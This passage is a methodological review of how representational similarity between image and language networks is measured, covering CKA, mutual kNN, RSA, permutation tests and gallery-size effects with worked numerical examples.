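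Studies conflict on whether the whole geometry converges. In the idealised world of Huh and colleagues, every similarity becomes the same in both networks, including the similarity between an orange and Bill Gates. Their best defence is that real captions leave out too much for this to happen, and the experiment with longer captions supports it. The best argument against convergence of the whole geometry is that Gröger and colleagues used the same captions for every measure, yet neighbour agreement (mutual kNN) kept rising with capability while most of the rise in CKA disappeared. Missing information could still limit CKA more than mutual kNN, so this result counts against such convergence but doesn't rule it out.

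Gröger et al. and You et al. also disagree about whether the convergence is only local. Gröger et al. find that the growth in mutual kNN is clearest for small k and levels off among the larger models at k = 100. You et al. find the same growth with a tree-based measure of the whole data set that ignores the size of distances. But at least half of the links in such a tree join nearest neighbours, and You et al. acknowledge that it captures only one kind of global structure. Their result shows that the CKA trend could have weakened for reasons other than scale, but it doesn't show that the arrangement of distant clusters converges. RSA with ranks would be a useful further test because it compares the order of all the distances, but neither paper includes it in its trend results.

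The two papers differ on distances mainly in the strength of their claims. Gröger and colleagues report that networks do not agree on local distances, while You and colleagues report that convergence is much weaker when distances have to match. The second, weaker claim has better support because a very narrow kernel can detect little. A more direct test would take only the neighbours that two networks share and check whether those closer in one network are also closer in the other.

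The last disagreement is over why wider models have higher CKA. Gröger and colleagues attribute most of the effect to chance. Bangachev and colleagues object that this explanation relies on matrices of independent random numbers, which real representations don't resemble. They argue that a wider layer has more room to keep attribute directions nearly perpendicular, which reduces bias and makes the networks themselves more similar. In 30 models, the directions found by sparse autoencoders were indeed closer to perpendicular in wider layers, but the raw representations were not.

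The objection applies to the theory but not to the correction, because the shuffles use the models' real activations. If width really made networks more similar, that similarity would depend on the true pairing and remain after calibration, but most of the CKA trend disappeared. Random directions also get closer to perpendicular as width increases, so the result for the 30 models doesn't show that width improves alignment. A real effect may exist alongside the chance one, and the raw correlation of 0.65 for debiased CKA is consistent with that.

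## What a rejection leaves open

When a permutation test rejects independence, we know that the pairing of photographs and captions matters, but not why. The similarity may come from the networks' design and the inputs they process, from different features that happen to vary together in the chosen inputs, or from broad categories such as "dog" and "boat", and each explanation needs a further test.

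### Untrained networks

Two language models usually process the same text, so comparing them with untrained models is more informative than a test of independence. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, studied 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and made this comparison for the 14 models with up to 14 billion. They gave each model 800 problems, 200 each from tests of mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, then did the same with random weights:

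| Average over pairs of models | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 5 | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang conclude that training drives the models apart from a similar starting point, the opposite of what the Platonic Representation Hypothesis implies.

They used ordinary linear CKA on centred activations and describe no debiasing. For 800 inputs and 4,096 independent units, the chance level would be 0.84. If random weights spread the activations over many directions and training concentrates them in a few, bias alone could produce the difference in CKA. But the untrained networks also score higher on mutual kNN, whose chance level is 5/799, or about 0.006, for trained and untrained networks alike. Bias therefore doesn't explain their greater similarity, though it may have exaggerated the gap in CKA.

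The comparison also depends on which layers are compared. In the same trained models, CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before the point where a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after it. The overall figure of 0.612 lies between the two, so it probably averages over both groups of layers. If so, the earlier layers of trained models are about as similar to each other as those of untrained networks, and the drop comes from the later layers, where each model prepares its own output.

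The untrained networks may be agreeing on something trivial. An untrained transformer mixes the tokens of a prompt almost evenly, so its representation at the last token mainly reflects which words came before. Problems from the same benchmark have similar wording and length, which may be enough for any two untrained models to separate the four benchmarks in the same way. The CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, before any mixing, fits this explanation. It is more likely that this value is zero because every prompt ended with the same token. Usama and Chang attribute it to the models' different vocabularies, but raw CKA is hardly ever exactly zero for data that vary.

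Using debiased CKA, Tang and colleagues found that trained language models were more similar than untrained ones. The two studies differ in their models, prompts and measures, and any of these differences could matter. Researchers therefore have to compute an untrained baseline with the same layers, inputs and preprocessing as for the trained models, rather than borrow one from another study.

### Removing the similarity of the inputs

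An untrained baseline is a level to compare a score with. Another approach is to subtract whatever the inputs explain and measure the similarity that remains. Gröger and colleagues cite a method of this kind that Cui and colleagues proposed in 2022, which uses regression to remove the effect of shared input statistics from RSA and CKA. A regression adjustment takes four steps:

1. Build a table of similarities between the inputs themselves, for example from the pixel values of the photographs.
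2. Use regression to predict the entries of X's similarity table from those of the input table, and keep the residuals, the part that the prediction misses.
3. Do the same for Y.
4. Compute the similarity score from the two tables of residuals.

If the score is an ordinary correlation, the result is the *partial correlation*

r = (r_XY − r_XZ × r_YZ) / √[(1 − r_XZ²)(1 − r_YZ²)],

where Z is the input table. Suppose the tables for X and Y have a correlation of 0.60. If their correlations with the input table are 0.80 and 0.75, the numerator is 0.60 − 0.60, and nothing remains. If both correlations with the input table are 0.50, the adjusted score is 0.47.

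The adjustment can remove only the similarity that the input table captures. Pixel distances are a crude measure of how photographs differ, and a linear regression misses nonlinear effects. Using an untrained network's similarity table as Z instead would also remove similarity due to the network's design. For photographs and captions, the regression needs two input tables, one for pixels and one for, say, word overlap.

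The regression can also remove too much. If photographs of dogs have similar colours and both networks have learned to recognise dogs, it subtracts some of what they learned, so an adjusted score of zero doesn't show that training contributed nothing. Correlating residuals and shuffling rows also amounts to a partial Mantel test, whose p-values are unreliable when the inputs depend on each other.

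### Different features with the same geometry

Two networks can also represent inputs at similar distances from one another while relying on different properties of those inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, began with two simple systems, one that compares inputs by the distance between them and another that uses the angle between them at the origin.

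Suppose one group of inputs lies around the point (1, 8) and another around (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 apart and the angle between them is 76 degrees, so the system that uses distances and the system that uses angles both separate the groups, and RSA is high. If the centres are instead at (1, 1) and (8, 8), they are still 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, so the system that uses angles no longer separates the groups and RSA is low. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleadingly high score a *mimic effect* and the change in score with the choice of inputs a *modulation effect*.

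They then produced the same effects in real networks:

1. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 and measured the distances between its representations of the ten classes.
2. They added one coloured pixel to every photograph, at a position that gave away the class. They chose the ten positions so that classes far apart in the network also had pixels far apart in the picture.
3. They trained another network on the altered photographs. It classified them perfectly but did no better than chance without the pixel, so it had learned nothing else of use.
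4. They compared the two networks on altered photographs. RSA was about as high as between two normally trained networks.

RSA was much lower when they chose pixel positions unrelated to the first network's distances. It was also low whenever they left out the pixel.

Dujmović and colleagues also tried this with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, an area that responds to whole objects. A network that relied on a patch of 5 × 5 pixels matched the recordings as well as a normally trained network did, as long as the patch positions reflected the distances in the macaque data.

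These experiments are contrived, because the researchers used one system's geometry to design the other's shortcut. So for a comparison with human brain scans, they placed the pixels by hand according to a hierarchy, without using the scans. Pixels for living things were near each other, and within that group faces were near faces and bodies near bodies. The resulting network again matched the scans as well as a normally trained one, while random positions gave a lower score. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship, so many features could produce the same hierarchy without deliberate design. Dujmović and colleagues don't claim to have found such a feature behind any published result.

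A permutation test would be correct to reject independence in these cases, because both networks' representations depend on the class of the photograph. But it would be a mistake to conclude that they depend on it through the same features.

Dujmović and colleagues describe two answers from defenders of RSA. The first is that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system. On this view, which philosophers call *holism*, two systems with the same distances between their representations represent the inputs in the same way by definition. The second comes from the neuroscientists Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Jörn Diedrichsen, who value the geometry because it determines what later stages of processing can read out, however the information is spread over individual neurons.

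Dujmović and colleagues accept that ignoring the arrangement of neurons can be useful, but they object to ignoring the properties of the inputs, which psychologists often want to know about. Holism doesn't remove the modulation effect either, since a score that holds for one set of photographs may not hold for another. They recommend RSA for testing specific predictions, such as a table of the distances expected if only brightness mattered.

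Landau and Keren go further than either side, arguing that a state's content depends partly on what the rest of the system does with it, which comparing distances cannot reveal. Usama and Chang tried to measure such use. They trained a probe on one language model to predict whether the model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe relied on changed 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one. They conclude that the models share this information but hardly use it. But the probe beat guessing by only about three percentage points, so the models may have shared little information in the first place.

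A researcher can test for a confounded feature by choosing new inputs in which it no longer varies with the others. If the image network might be relying on green backgrounds, the new photographs should include dogs in kitchens and ferries beside green hills. A score that stays high across several such sets of inputs is better evidence than a high score on one. Dujmović and colleagues also recommend "controversial stimuli", inputs chosen because the models make different predictions about them.

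### Agreement on categories in larger galleries

Broad categories can explain much of a neighbour score if there are few inputs to choose from. Among 1,024 photographs from Wikipedia, the nearest neighbour of a beagle may be any other dog, simply because there is no second beagle. Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 photographs and captions as queries and enlarged the *gallery*, the set in which the networks look for neighbours. They used up to one million pairs from Wikipedia and 15 million from the wider web, and removed duplicates first. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, mutual kNN fell steeply:

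| Gallery | k = 10 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The networks shared an average of 1.35 of every ten neighbours in the smaller gallery and 0.08 in the larger one. In the larger gallery, only about one query in a thousand had the same nearest neighbour in both networks.

Mutual kNN doesn't have to fall this way. For k = 1, the score between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45 at every gallery size, and the score between two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62. DINOv2 and CLIP, which have different training methods, had a lower score, but it was also far more stable than the image–text score. The score between image and text models fell about fiftyfold, while scores within a modality fell by half at most. The image–text drop also appeared with larger models, with other image and language models, and when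 Koepke and colleagues repeated the layer search for each gallery.

But when the number of neighbours, k, stayed at 1% of the gallery (ten out of 1,024, or 150,000 out of 15 million), agreement between images and text stayed about the same as the gallery grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original experiment measured agreement on broad categories.

A simple model shows why the fixed-k score would fall. Suppose two networks agree perfectly on 14 equally large categories and on nothing else, so that each network's neighbours are a random selection from the query's category. The overlap is then k divided by the size of the category, or 14k/n:

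| Gallery | Chance, k = 10 | Categories only, k = 10 | Observed, k = 10 | Categories only, k = n/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.0098 | 0.14 | 0.135 | 0.14 |
| 15 million | 0.0000007 | 0.000009 | 0.008 | 0.14 |

With k = 10, the categories-only score shrinks towards zero as the gallery grows but is always 14 times the chance level, so even a small overlap can be far above chance. If k is instead set to 1% of the gallery, the score stays at 0.14. Agreement on about 14 categories would be enough to explain the result with 1,024 pairs.

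The 14 categories would not explain the result with 15 million items, where the observed overlap of 0.008 is about 860 times what they would produce. The networks would reach that overlap if they both picked their ten neighbours at random from the same 1,250 items, a much smaller group than a broad category.

Koepke and colleagues report that agreement in the largest gallery is about 800 times chance. Their own figures imply about 12,000 times, and a ratio of 800 would fit a gallery of one million. They still give the excess little weight, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail, not just the coarse one.

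Gröger and colleagues treat the neighbour agreement that survives calibration as the structure that networks converge on. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are local only in a loose sense. In their view, this "local" agreement and the "global" agreement that mostly disappears under calibration reflect the same coarse overlap.

The low overlap matters more than the multiple of chance in judging whether networks are converging on one representation. The multiple is more relevant to the weaker claim that they agree on more than broad categories, and 12,000 times chance would be strong evidence for that claim if the matches were genuine. But many may not be. An overlap of 0.008 amounts to only about 80 common neighbours across all 1,024 queries, and Koepke and colleagues found that the matches they inspected in the largest galleries were mostly near-duplicates their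 filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. Stricter filtering, or the same search with an untrained image network, would show how many matches depend on such copies.

### Captions, multiple matches and newer models

The low overlap may also be due to information missing from the captions. Before duplicates were removed, the caption "Town hall" appeared 2,361 times in the Wikipedia collection, and it doesn't contain enough information for a language model to identify the town hall in the photograph. Koepke and colleagues used a Gemini model to write new captions for the million photographs, averaging 478 words each. The new captions raised the scores at every gallery size, but the scores still fell as the gallery grew.

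They also tested this on ImageNet photographs with captions of several lengths. Agreement between image and language models rose with caption length and levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that length, CKA between DINOv2 and the language models was 83% to 92% of its value between image models, but RSA was only 51% to 58% of its value between image models. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 when only the three largest principal components of each were kept. Adding the remaining components lowered RSA to 0.55 but changed CKA by only 0.01. RSA dropped very little for pairs of image models or pairs of language models.

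The smaller components therefore contain structure shared by models of the same modality but not across modalities. Koepke and colleagues describe images and text as overlapping *Umwelten*, borrowing the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for an animal's own perceptual world. This finding is the best evidence that missing words aren't the whole explanation. But even 500 words leave out much of a photograph, and which details were included depended on Gemini.

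Pairing each item with several others also lowers mutual kNN. Suppose an image generator makes 12 pictures from the caption "a beagle on a lawn". In the image network, the nearest neighbours of one picture are the other 11. The text network has only one such caption, so its nearest neighbour is another caption, perhaps about a poodle. Koepke and colleagues tested this using up to 12 generated images per caption, and separately up to 11 generated captions per image:

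| | Mutual kNN, k = 10 | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding images per caption | 0.119 → 0.012 | 0.63–0.66 throughout | 0.56–0.59 throughout |
| Adding captions per image | 0.110 → 0.008 | 0.47–0.50 throughout | 0.37–0.40 throughout |

They attribute this drop to a limitation of mutual kNN rather than to disagreement between the networks, because CKA and RSA hardly changed. They also tried a version of mutual kNN that fixes the size of the neighbourhood by distance and counts matches to the same source item, and it stayed stable too.

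The tendency for agreement to grow with capability also looks weaker. With one million pairs and k = 10, more capable language models no longer agreed better with DINOv2, but the trend returned when k was set to 1% of the gallery. In the original setting with 1,024 pairs, a line fitted to 19 older language models helped predict the mutual kNN of 36 newer ones on only two of six benchmarks, and for calibrated RSA and CKA it helped on none.

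A failed prediction doesn't necessarily mean that the trend is flat, because the old line could predict worse than the newer models' average even if their similarity rose at the same rate from a lower level. Curves fitted without assuming a straight line are better evidence, and for RSA and CKA these flattened among the newer models. The result also held for all four sizes of DINOv2. But DINOv2 itself didn't improve, and a fixed image model can limit how far any language model can agree with it. Koepke and colleagues leave the further test of improving the language and image models together to future work.

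Smaller experiments with 100,000 videos and 100,000 sound recordings gave the same pattern. As the gallery grew, agreement with text fell if k was fixed and stayed stable if k grew too. Agreement with video was slightly higher for more capable language models, but agreement with sound was not.

### Shuffling within categories

A larger gallery is an indirect way to look for agreement inside categories. A direct one is to test the known-factor null by shuffling captions only within each category. Suppose there are three photographs of dogs and three of boats, with these distances:

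| Pair | Distance in X (images) | Distance in Y (text) |
|---|---|---|
| Beagle – terrier | 2 | 3 |
| Beagle – poodle | 3 | 4 |
| Poodle – terrier | 4 | 5 |
| Sailing boat – canoe | 2 | 3 |
| Sailing boat – ferry | 4 | 5 |
| Ferry – canoe | 5 | 6 |
| Any dog – any boat | 10 | 10 |

The score is the correlation between the two sets of distances, which depends only on the sum of the products of matched distances. The nine dog–boat pairs contribute 900, the dog–dog pairs 2×3 + 3×4 + 4×5 = 38, and the boat–boat pairs 2×3 + 4×5 + 5×6 = 56, for a total of 994.

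Within each category, three captions can go with three photographs in six ways, so 6 × 6 = 36 pairings keep every caption in its category. None of the other 35 reaches 994. The p-value is therefore 1/36, or about 0.028, the smallest this test can give.

Now suppose that the text network puts the dogs in the opposite order, with distances of 5, 4 and 3. The dogs then contribute only 34, and the total is 990. Twelve of the 36 pairings reach that, so the test finds no evidence of agreement inside the categories. A free shuffle of all six captions gives a very different answer:

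| | Same order for the dogs | Opposite order for the dogs |
|---|---|---|
| All 720 pairings | p = 1/720, or 0.001 | p = 18/720, or 0.025 |
| 36 pairings within categories | p = 1/36, or 0.028 | p = 12/36, or 0.33 |

With the opposite order, the free shuffle still rejects independence, mostly because both networks separate dogs from boats.

In real data, the distances between individual dogs and individual boats also vary, and the same shuffle tests whether the networks agree on those.

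ImageNet would be a good dataset for a within-class shuffle because it has 50 validation photographs in each of 1,000 classes. Koepke and colleagues describe a null distribution made by reassigning captions among all the photographs, not just within classes. But they did compute RSA separately within each class, and found that agreement between image and language models was 77% to 85% of the agreement between image models. Networks that agreed only on classes would be unlikely to produce this result, so a within-class shuffle would probably reject the known-factor null.

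These figures also complicate their claim that the gap is widest for the finest structure. Inside classes, the networks came closer to the image–image level than they did over all photographs, where RSA reached only 51% to 58%. With 1,000 equal classes, about 99.9% of all pairs are of photographs from different classes, so the overall score depends little on how photographs are arranged within a class. When Koepke and colleagues averaged each class into a single point, RSA between images and text was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models. The networks therefore seem to disagree most about how individual photographs relate to individual photographs in other classes.

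The choice of categories limits what the test can show. If the category is "dog", a rejection may mean only that both networks separate beagles from poodles. Repeating the test with breeds as the categories would rule that out, but it needs several photographs of each breed and has less power when a breed has only a few. Even photographs of beagles differ in background, lighting and the number of animals, and the networks' agreement on any of these could lead to a rejection.
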